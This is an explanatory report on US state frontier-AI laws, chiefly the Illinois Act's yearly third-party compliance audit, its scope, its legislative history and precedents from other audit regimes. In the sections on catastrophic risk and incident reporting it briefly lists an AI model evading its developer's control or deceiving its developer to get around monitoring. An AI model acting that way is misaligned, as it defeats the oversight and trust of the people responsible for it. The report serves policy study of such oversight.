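# Third-party audits of frontier AI developers under US state law, and how trade-secret and national-security protections limit them

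## The state laws on frontier AI and where the yearly audit comes from

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws on frontier AI, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to train. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Only Illinois also requires these developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they followed the law and their own plan.

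That duty comes from section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Public Act 104-0538; "the Illinois Act"). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in Chicago on July 6, 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Latham & Watkins' client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7, which looks like a mistake. The audit duty starts in 2028, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under it.

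### Which models and which companies

The Illinois Act defines a foundation model as one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. A **frontier model** is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The research group Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act sets its own threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many.

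A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts training, a frontier model. A **large frontier developer** is one that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Affiliates are companies under common control, so the total for a laboratory inside a big corporation includes the whole corporation's revenue. Only large frontier developers must have a framework and an audit.

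Some cases show where these lines fall:

- A start-up raises several billion dollars from investors, trains a model well past 10^26 operations and sells nothing. Investment is not revenue, so the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one, and it owes no audit.
- A retailer with huge sales and a small AI team trains one model past the line. It is a large frontier developer, because the revenue need not come from AI.
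- A large company takes a frontier model that somebody else trained and fine-tunes it slightly. California and New York tie the label to computing power that the company itself has used or intends to use, which suggests that it escapes. The Illinois wording is shorter and probably comes to the same thing, though a court could read it differently.

There is no official list yet of the companies that meet both tests, but the firms that already have safety frameworks are a reasonable starting point for a guess. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, plus "a handful of others", as the targets of California's law. Illinois uses the same thresholds, so those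 four are the most likely to be covered there too.

It is less clear which other developers qualify. Epoch AI's review of very large models lists xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance among the developers with enough hardware to train at that scale, but they may not have used it that way on a single model. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia easily meet the revenue test, but it is uncertain whether they have themselves trained a model above the compute threshold. It is also uncertain whether ByteDance, a Chinese company, falls within the Act's territorial reach. Latham & Watkins reads the Act as covering developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois.

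Some of this guesswork should end soon, because from January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency), which administers the Act. The Agency must publish the names of those that have filed. The list will still depend on companies identifying themselves, since outsiders can rarely measure how much computing power went into a model.

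A threshold set at a fixed number of operations also covers more and more models as training runs grow. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. Illinois has no such review of the thresholds, although the Agency may recommend updates to the Act in the yearly report it must produce from 2029.

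### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Everything in the framework, and so a good part of what an auditor will check, turns on one definition. In the Illinois Act, a **catastrophic risk** is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

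1. give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that a person could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from the model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

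The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the term suggests. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to break into a power company and does $2 billion of damage, with a human choosing every step. On the plain wording, the definition doesn't cover this attack, because it involves no listed weapon, the model has not escaped anyone's control, and the second item covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. The same attack would be covered if the gang gave the model a target and left it to carry out the attack unsupervised. A developer may well guard against both, but its framework is only required to address the second.

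California and New York use the same definition, with the same 50 people and the same $1 billion.

### The frontier AI framework

A **frontier AI framework** is a document in which a developer sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Companies created these frameworks before any state required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the practice to September 2023, when several developers began publishing such policies. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to publish them, and four more joined later. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

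A framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the steps that follow when a model reaches one. In a hypothetical example, a developer classes a model as dangerous if it could guide someone with ordinary training in biology through making a known pathogen. The developer tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the framework calls for certain protections before release, perhaps filters on the model's answers and tighter security around its weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need in order to copy the model). Someone senior then has to decide whether the protections are good enough.

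Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* observes that these policies vary in rigor and detail, which was part of the case for legislation. In SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature therefore made the voluntary frameworks mandatory, and the other two states followed.

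The framework must cover ten topics, and the requirements are nearly identical in all three states. Besides thresholds, protections and the review before release, these include the use of recognized standards, the security of unreleased weights, the response to safety incidents, internal governance, and the criteria for updating the framework. The framework must also cover the risks of models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. New York requires slightly more, because developers there must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

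The tenth topic is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. A developer can satisfy it by describing what it does, and Latham & Watkins call it a "self-described policy commitment". These assessments mainly test what models can do and whether safeguards hold, which differs from the Illinois audit, where the auditor examines the company's compliance.

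Under all three laws, the developer chooses its own thresholds. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, and it can face a civil penalty for breaking it. Awkwardly, a company with a strict and specific framework gives an auditor far more to find fault with than a company that promises little.

### The duties the three states share

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a **transparency report** before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Illinois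 also requires these summaries in machine-readable form.

A model requires a transparency report only when it is deployed, meaning made available to a third party. A model that a company keeps for its own staff never requires one, however capable it is. For such models, the three laws rely on the framework and on confidential reports to the state. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

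The remaining shared duty is to report **critical safety incidents**. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

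The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself. If a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model's weights and nobody is hurt, the first item does not apply, and the developer must file an incident report with the state only if another item applies.

The laws part ways on speed, on fines and above all on the audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (Illinois Act) |
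|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, for large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

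In all three states, the deadline drops to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to a suitable authority such as the police.

### New York's missing audit

The New York column may differ from other descriptions of the law, because some still in circulation are based on an earlier version. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for instance, lists audit obligations under the RAISE Act and gives July 1, 2027 as the law's starting date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a July 2026 memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, attributes to New York a threshold of 100 people and a test of $100 million in computing costs, neither of which is in the current text.

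The confusion arose because the RAISE Act was rewritten after it was signed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole article with a new one closely modeled on California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has ten sections, from definitions to rulemaking, and none requires an audit. The state office that administers the law may consider further reporting and publication requirements, but that power probably doesn't extend to requiring audits.

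### The Illinois timetable

The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duties to publish transparency reports, report incidents and submit summaries on internal use have no later start date, so they appear to apply from that day, along with the disclosure statement. The duty to write, publish and follow a framework begins on January 1, 2028.

During 2027, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois will not yet require it to have a framework. This gap should matter little in practice, since California has required frameworks since January 2026 and New York will from January 2027.

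The audit duty also begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets the definition of a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that met the definition before October 2027 gets no extra time. If a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, the company meets the definition on January 1, 2029, because the test is based on the preceding calendar year. Its audit duty then begins on April 1, but its framework is due immediately because the 90 days apply only to the audit.

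The duty to "annually retain" an auditor begins on these dates, but the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for the auditor to finish. Once the developer receives the audit report, it has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a summary. The first public reports could therefore appear well into 2028 or later.

### Laws about auditors in California and Virginia

Two California laws from September 2026 regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 sets up a state registry and, from January 1, 2029, bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting covered AI audits, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 requires the state to draw up criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating expert auditors as independent verification organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Virginia's HB 797, included in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified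 Acts* (2026), only ordered a study of whether to create a framework for such organizations, with a report due on November 1, 2026. None of the three requires a developer to undergo an audit, and a clause in SB 813 makes this explicit.

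## Should the law require an outside audit?

The case for a mandatory audit depends on four claims:

1. The state and the public cannot rely on what developers publish about their own safety work.
2. An outsider can check it.
3. Companies behave better when they know that an outsider will check.
4. The improvement is worth the money and the exposure of sensitive material.

An audit that changed nothing inside a company could still inform the state, but that would be a much weaker reason to make companies pay for one. American legislators have argued over these claims since 2024, and Illinois is the first state to enact an audit clause.

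### Are developers' own statements enough?

Scott Wisor says in WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies "grade their own homework". Wisor is policy director at Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that backed the Illinois bill. His complaint holds even if nobody lies, because the people who test a model for dangerous abilities work for a company that wants to release it, often before a rival releases something similar. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic acknowledged that without a law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025).

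The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 came to a similar view. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned it from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The group compared AI with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it, and called transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) treats this as a recommendation for third-party audits. That reading is generous, because the working group mostly had in mind outside researchers who test models, and it wanted legal protection for them. Still, the same worry about self-reporting supports a yearly check of a company's compliance.

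The obvious objection is that an outside audit may add little because the law already forbids developers from lying about safety. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's framework, and it protects safety staff who report violations.

An outside audit could catch violations that a developer's compliance staff don't know about. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model before its own engineers use it widely. One team starts using a new model two weeks early, the tests later come back clean, and nobody tells the compliance staff. The company then announces that it followed its framework. The announcement is probably lawful, because SB 53's ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The early use is still a violation because it broke the framework,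 but the people who would report it don't know it happened. An auditor could find it quickly by comparing the date of first use with the date of the tests.

An outside audit is less useful against deliberate fraud than against ordinary lapses, because a company willing to deceive the public may also deceive the auditor. Ordinary lapses are probably more common than fraud.

### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

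California's legislature accepted this reasoning in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance. The public and the attorney general would have received redacted records, and the attorney general could have demanded the full versions. The bill would also have created a state board to set auditing standards, which the Illinois Act does not do.

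Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He didn't mention audits, so the veto is weak evidence of whether he opposed them.

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The bill had no audit clause when he introduced it, but a July amendment required independent audits from 2030. Amendments in early September removed that requirement, shortly before the final votes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left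 outside auditors without any.

The committee did not say who asked for the audit clause to be removed. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed it unless amended. In the part of their joint letter that the committee printed, those three welcomed the recent changes but complained about trade secrets, penalties and whistleblower rules. City & State (2025) attributes the significant changes in SB 53 to wealthy AI developers in general. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which company or association wanted the audits removed, or why.

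New York's record is more confusing. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote in a memo that AI laboratories needed to do four things, including having a third party review their safety plans. As introduced in March 2025, the bill would have required large developers to hire auditors to verify compliance and report every year to the attorney general.

Accounts differ on when New York removed the audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that the state passed the requirement, then quietly removed it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. JD Supra also describes the signed law as containing an audit duty. MultiState reports that an earlier amendment to the bill removed the requirement.

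The dates support MultiState's account. New York marks successive versions of a bill with letters, and Open States, a legislation tracker, lists version A on June 3, 2025, version B on June 9, and passage on June 12. JD Supra cites version A. The later amendment, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the text "as proposed" in version B, so the legislature had passed version B. The audit clause was therefore probably removed between June 3 and June 9, before the vote and months before the governor negotiated any changes. None of these accounts identifies who asked for the cut or gives a reason.

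City & State reports that Governor Kathy Hochul later opened talks with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, which by then had no audit clause either. California's decision to drop audits made it less likely that New York would bring them back.

Michigan's HB 4668, which was introduced in 2025 but has not become law, would also require a yearly third-party audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists it among the state bills that point to a growing consensus on safety frameworks.

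This history is weak evidence against audits. Nobody in California or New York published a finding that audits would fail. Legislators gave up the audit requirements while bargaining over other things, and the public record doesn't show what they received in return.

### Who stood where in Illinois

The Illinois bill passed both chambers within two weeks of its backers announcing it on May 13, 2026. The Senate passed it 52-5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110-0 on May 27. The House vote comes from NBC News, as cited in anintent (2026).

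The audit clause was the main point of dispute in committee. Senate Republican Leader John Curran complained that nothing in the first version would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as the auditor, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Amendments then specified who could perform an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. The state's emergency management agency, Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans had all made requests or recommendations.

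OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), later listed "independent, objective audits" among three core elements that state laws should share. He also argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, so OpenAI supports an audit of compliance but probably not state testing of models. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that the company also endorsed California's two bills on AI auditors in September 2026. Anthropic told WIRED that it was the first AI laboratory to support the Illinois bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, described the bill as a baseline for every leading developer.

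Nair suspects that companies asking to be audited want a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. That explanation is less convincing for the audit itself, because a newcomer below the $500 million threshold would not need one. A company that already spends heavily on safety may also want its rivals to bear the same cost. Lehane has said publicly that OpenAI also wants states to pass matching laws, which would spare it a patchwork of different ones.

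Most of the organized opposition came from trade associations:

- TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told senators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. She said this after the amendments.
- NetChoice, which lobbies for internet companies, opposed the bill in the House and then asked the governor for a veto.
- The Chamber of Progress asked lawmakers to reject the bill on the day of the House vote. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called the regime "all liability and no standards".
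- The Consumer Technology Association wanted Illinois to wait and see how the laws in California and New York worked.
- The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the expense and to Illinois departing from the other two states.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association was also opposed. These positions are not necessarily those of particular developers. The Chamber of Progress lists Google and Amazon among its partners, but a partner may not agree with every letter, and NetChoice states that its views are not necessarily those of its members.

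### Can an outsider check?

The fullest case that outsiders cannot audit AI developers comes from Amy Bos (2026), NetChoice's vice president of government affairs, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. One of Bos's two arguments is that the profession doesn't exist. The bill demands audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Bos says there are no recognized certifications, no licensing and no settled method. In Bos's view, companies would be unable to find the auditors the bill requires and would risk a penalty of up to $3 million. NetChoice (2026) called this an impossible bar in its letter asking for a veto.

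The other argument is that some of the underlying terms are too vague for anyone to audit. For instance, the definition of catastrophic risk includes certain conduct by a model without "meaningful" human oversight. Bos asks whether a human must review every decision or every tenth one, or whether remote monitoring is enough.

Calling the audits "impossible" looks too strong. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, even though they would have to find and pay the auditors and would face the penalties if they couldn't. Wisor expects developers could use the four biggest accounting firms or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of research organizations that includes METR. Whether there are enough such firms and organizations, and whether they are independent enough, are serious questions about who may be an auditor. But a shortage would make audits slow, expensive or poor before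 it made them impossible.

Opponents and supporters also disagree about what should come first. Bos proposed studying whether the auditors and standards exist before considering any mandate. Virginia's study and California's two laws on auditors fit that order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues instead that a mandate starting in 2028 leaves time to prepare and gives people a reason to build the profession. This argument has some merit, since few firms will train staff for work that no client has to buy.

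The Consumer Technology Association (2026) made a weaker argument for delay, that lawmakers should evaluate the results in California and New York before acting in Illinois. Neither state requires an audit, so after several years Illinois lawmakers would learn a good deal about frameworks and incident reports but almost nothing about whether auditors can do this job.

The argument from vagueness is harder to answer. The usual reply is that the auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own framework, and so doesn't have to decide what "meaningful" oversight is in general. That works if the framework is specific. If a developer promises that two named officers will sign a written risk assessment before each release, the auditor can ask for the assessments and check the signatures and dates. But the NYU center also quotes the phrase "we may also solicit external expert input"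 from existing frameworks, and a company complies with that whether or not it consults any experts.

An outsider can therefore check some of what developers promise, depending on how they word it. TechNet's worry about subjective judgments applies mostly to promises between these two extremes, such as a commitment to "adequate" protections, where two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the developer kept it.

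### Does being checked change conduct?

There is no evidence from frontier AI yet. Earlier legally required audits are the nearest substitute, and their record is mixed.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the least similar of them. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different sexes and races, and the employer posts a summary online. For the 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants.

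Under 5 percent of the employers had an audit, but that doesn't mean the other 95 percent broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may decide that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to count, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers chose the word "null" for this reason. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's review of 32 companies had found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

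Illinois will probably avoid much of this. It will deal with a handful of well-known companies, and the Agency will publish the names of those that file disclosure statements, so a missing audit report from a leading laboratory would be easy to notice. The New York City audit also measures a tool's output, while the Illinois audit examines a company's behavior. Still, in Illinois as in New York City, a mandate does little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and the state rarely checks.

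Audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act are a closer match, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) makes the comparison. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor assesses whether the platform has met its legal duties, which include managing serious risks to the public, and followed any voluntary codes it has joined. The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audit reports came out in late 2024.

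Auditors gave several of those platforms a negative overall opinion. Under the EU rules, a single failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, but the opinions still show that auditors paid by very large technology companies will sometimes report failures. A platform must then publish its response to the auditor's recommendations and explain any that it rejects.

It is much harder to say whether the platforms changed because of the audits, since an improvement in Europe could easily owe more to the Commission than to the auditors. The Commission was investigating some of the platforms at the same time and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $6 billion, two thousand times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

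Facebook offers the most worrying precedent. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook designed the program and hired the assessor, the accounting firm PwC. PwC concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively during the two years to February 2017.

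During those same two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data that an app had collected from Facebook users. The public heard the full story only in March 2018, from journalists and a whistleblower. In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for violating the 2012 order. The assessments had not prevented or revealed the violations.

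The arrangement in Illinois is uncomfortably similar, because a company there will also write its own program and hire the firm that checks it. The main differences are that the Illinois audit is annual and the public will receive a redacted report.

The results under the FTC's new order were more encouraging. The order required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests, and not to rely primarily on what managers said. It also gave the FTC power to approve and remove the assessor. In May 2023, when the FTC proposed further restrictions on the company, it cited an assessor's finding of several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. The stronger requirements can't fully explain that finding, because the company was also under much more scrutiny by then.

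The best evidence on conduct comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain industrial plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on a randomized trial covering 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Others received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone else would repeat some of the measurements.

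Under the old arrangement, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Pollution is much easier to measure than compliance with a safety framework, and factories in Gujarat differ greatly from AI laboratories. Even so, the study examined a legally required yearly audit and had a proper control group. It supports the conditional claim that outside checks can change what companies do if the auditors have good reason to report the truth. In Illinois, the developer hires and pays the auditor, which is closer to the old arrangement that worked badly.

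### Is it worth the cost and the exposure?

Jeremy Kudon, executive director of the American Innovators Network, told Illinois lawmakers that audits would drain money from start-ups with few or no lawyers. This objection is weak because the $500 million revenue threshold exempts such start-ups. If an audit cost $2 million a year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, it would take 0.4 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue and a far smaller share of the others'. Kudon also argued that $500 million will seem less and less as the industry grows. That is a fair point, and lawmakers can raise the threshold.

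Bos also predicts that developers, investors and researchers would prefer other states. If Latham & Watkins are right that the Act reaches models deployed or operated in Illinois, a company that moved its office would also have to give up its Illinois customers to avoid the Act.

The legal definition of a catastrophe, which starts at $1 billion in property damage, gives a rough scale for an audit's potential benefit. An audit that costs $2 million a year would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident by 0.2 percentage points. A smaller reduction would justify the expense if the catastrophe were larger or killed people. Nobody knows whether an audit reduces the risk that much, but the required reduction is small enough that cost alone is a poor reason to reject the mandate.

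The risk that audits will expose sensitive material is a better reason for caution. Kovacevich warned that the bill would force companies to show sensitive systems to untested auditors. In the fight over SB 53, three trade associations had similarly warned that criminals or foreign governments might try to steal the risk summaries that developers send to the state. In the same invented example, suppose that letting auditors in raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident by 1 in 1,000, because an intruder could steal something through the auditor's computers. The audit would then have to reduce the other risks by 3 in 1,000, rather than 2, to break even. The added risk depends on what the auditor sees and how it handles the material, and the Illinois Act lets developers impose safeguards on both.

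A clean audit report can make officials and customers less watchful than they would have been with no report. Bos warned that audits of undefined duties would be "theater", and PwC's favorable assessment of Facebook supports her warning. A mandate may also push developers toward vaguer promises.

The NYU center suggests that other states address weak frameworks by setting substantive standards for them. Auditors would then have a firmer basis for their checks than the company's own wording. But the center acknowledges that experts still dispute how to measure AI safety, and a state that set its standards too early could have auditors verifying the wrong things.

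## What the audit examines

In the Illinois compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer did what section 10 of the Illinois Act requires, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the developer's models are safe, though some published summaries suggest a broader audit.

### The duties in section 10

Under section 10(d), the auditor must check "compliance with the requirements of this Section". Section 10 gives a large frontier developer these duties:

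- write, publish and follow a framework that covers the ten topics, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model that it deploys, with summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the Agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework;
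- redact published documents only on the grounds that the Act allows, describe and justify each redaction as far as those grounds permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The audit duty is also in section 10, so from the second year an auditor can check whether the developer published the previous audit report on time and kept an unredacted copy.

Three other duties are in different sections: reporting critical safety incidents (section 15), filing a disclosure statement (section 18) and protecting whistleblowers (section 20). As the law is worded, the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer complies with any of them.

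Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. Levi and colleagues, Cooley, Latham & Watkins and Clark Hill describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with only the section on frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* likewise describes one limited to "the Act's framework requirements". Wilson Sonsini first gives the narrow description, then writes that the report must address whether the developer complied with "the law".

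The narrow reading fits the text better, because the Illinois General Assembly used both "this Act" and "this Section" in section 10(d). The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything published under "this Act" but audits compliance with "this Section". Morrison Foerster's wording is slightly too narrow, though, because section 10 also covers transparency reports and false statements.

The best argument for the wide reading comes from section 17, which lets a developer comply with an approved federal regime instead of the Illinois Act. The federal regime must require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and "critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. That condition would be odd if the Illinois audit didn't cover incident reporting.

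The bill's history weakens this argument. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's first rewrite, the *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, didn't contain the condition. Her second, of May 19, added it but kept "this Section" in the audit clause. If legislators had wanted the audit to cover the whole Act, they could have changed that phrase at the same time. A court could still decide otherwise.

The dispute matters less in practice because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer violates section 15 by telling the state about a reportable incident nine days after discovering it, when the deadline was 72 hours. If the developer promised in its framework to report incidents within the legal deadlines, the delay also violates the framework, so the audit covers it. If the framework only describes how engineers contain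 an incident, the auditor can ignore the late report.

The Act doesn't state what period an audit must cover. This matters most in the first year, because the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who started work in January 2028 could examine only a few weeks of required compliance with the framework. Transparency reports from 2027 could provide some additional evidence. An audit that covered most of 2028 would be more useful, but the public might not see the report until 2029.

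### What the report must contain

The auditor's report must include seven items:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any "material deviations", with an explanation of each and its rationale, and any recommendations for improving how the developer ensures compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
4. a list of the people involved in the audit;
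5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
6. the methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The May 11 version had only four items, including "any identified instances of noncompliance". The May 19 version added the staff list, the conflicts and the methodology, but narrowed the instances of noncompliance to material deviations. If a developer publishes a change to its framework on day 31, one day late, the auditor can leave it out as immaterial under the final text, whereas the earlier text would have required an auditor who noticed it to report it.

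The Act does not define "substantially complied" or "material deviations". Lawyers generally use "substantial compliance" to mean meeting a rule's essential requirements despite minor defects. In financial auditing, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. State officials and the public rely on the audit report, so a sensible test is whether a deviation would change their view of how the developer handles catastrophic risk. Skipping a test of a model's weapons-related capabilities would probably be material, while leaving one language off the list in a transparency report would not.

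Repeated small lapses are harder to classify. Suppose a framework requires a written risk review before each of 40 internal launches, and staff finish 12 of the reviews a day or two late. No single delay matters much, but a 30 percent failure rate suggests nobody is enforcing the rule. An auditor could treat the delays together as a material deviation or as a weakness in internal controls. Both choices are defensible, so auditors at two companies could report the same conduct differently.

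In Illinois, a material deviation doesn't necessarily rule out substantial compliance. Under the EU rule, one failure makes the overall opinion negative, but Illinois only requires the auditor to describe the deviation. An auditor could therefore conclude that a developer substantially complied except for one serious failure. The developer could still be penalized, because the penalty clause covers any failure to comply with the framework and doesn't contain the word "substantially".

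### Internal controls

**Internal controls** are the people, procedures and records a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules, though DLA Piper notes that the Act doesn't define the term. The auditor must assess these controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff responsible for "such implementation", which DLA Piper takes to mean carrying out the framework. "Such implementation" may be a drafting slip, because the May 11 version referred to staff responsible for "ensuring compliance", and the later text replaced those words without making clear what the staff had to implement.

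Latham & Watkins suggest what an auditor might look for:

- a chief AI safety officer or someone in an equivalent role;
- oversight of catastrophic risk by the board or a committee;
- written procedures for escalating safety incidents;
- periodic internal reviews of compliance with the framework;
- a controlled process for changing the framework.

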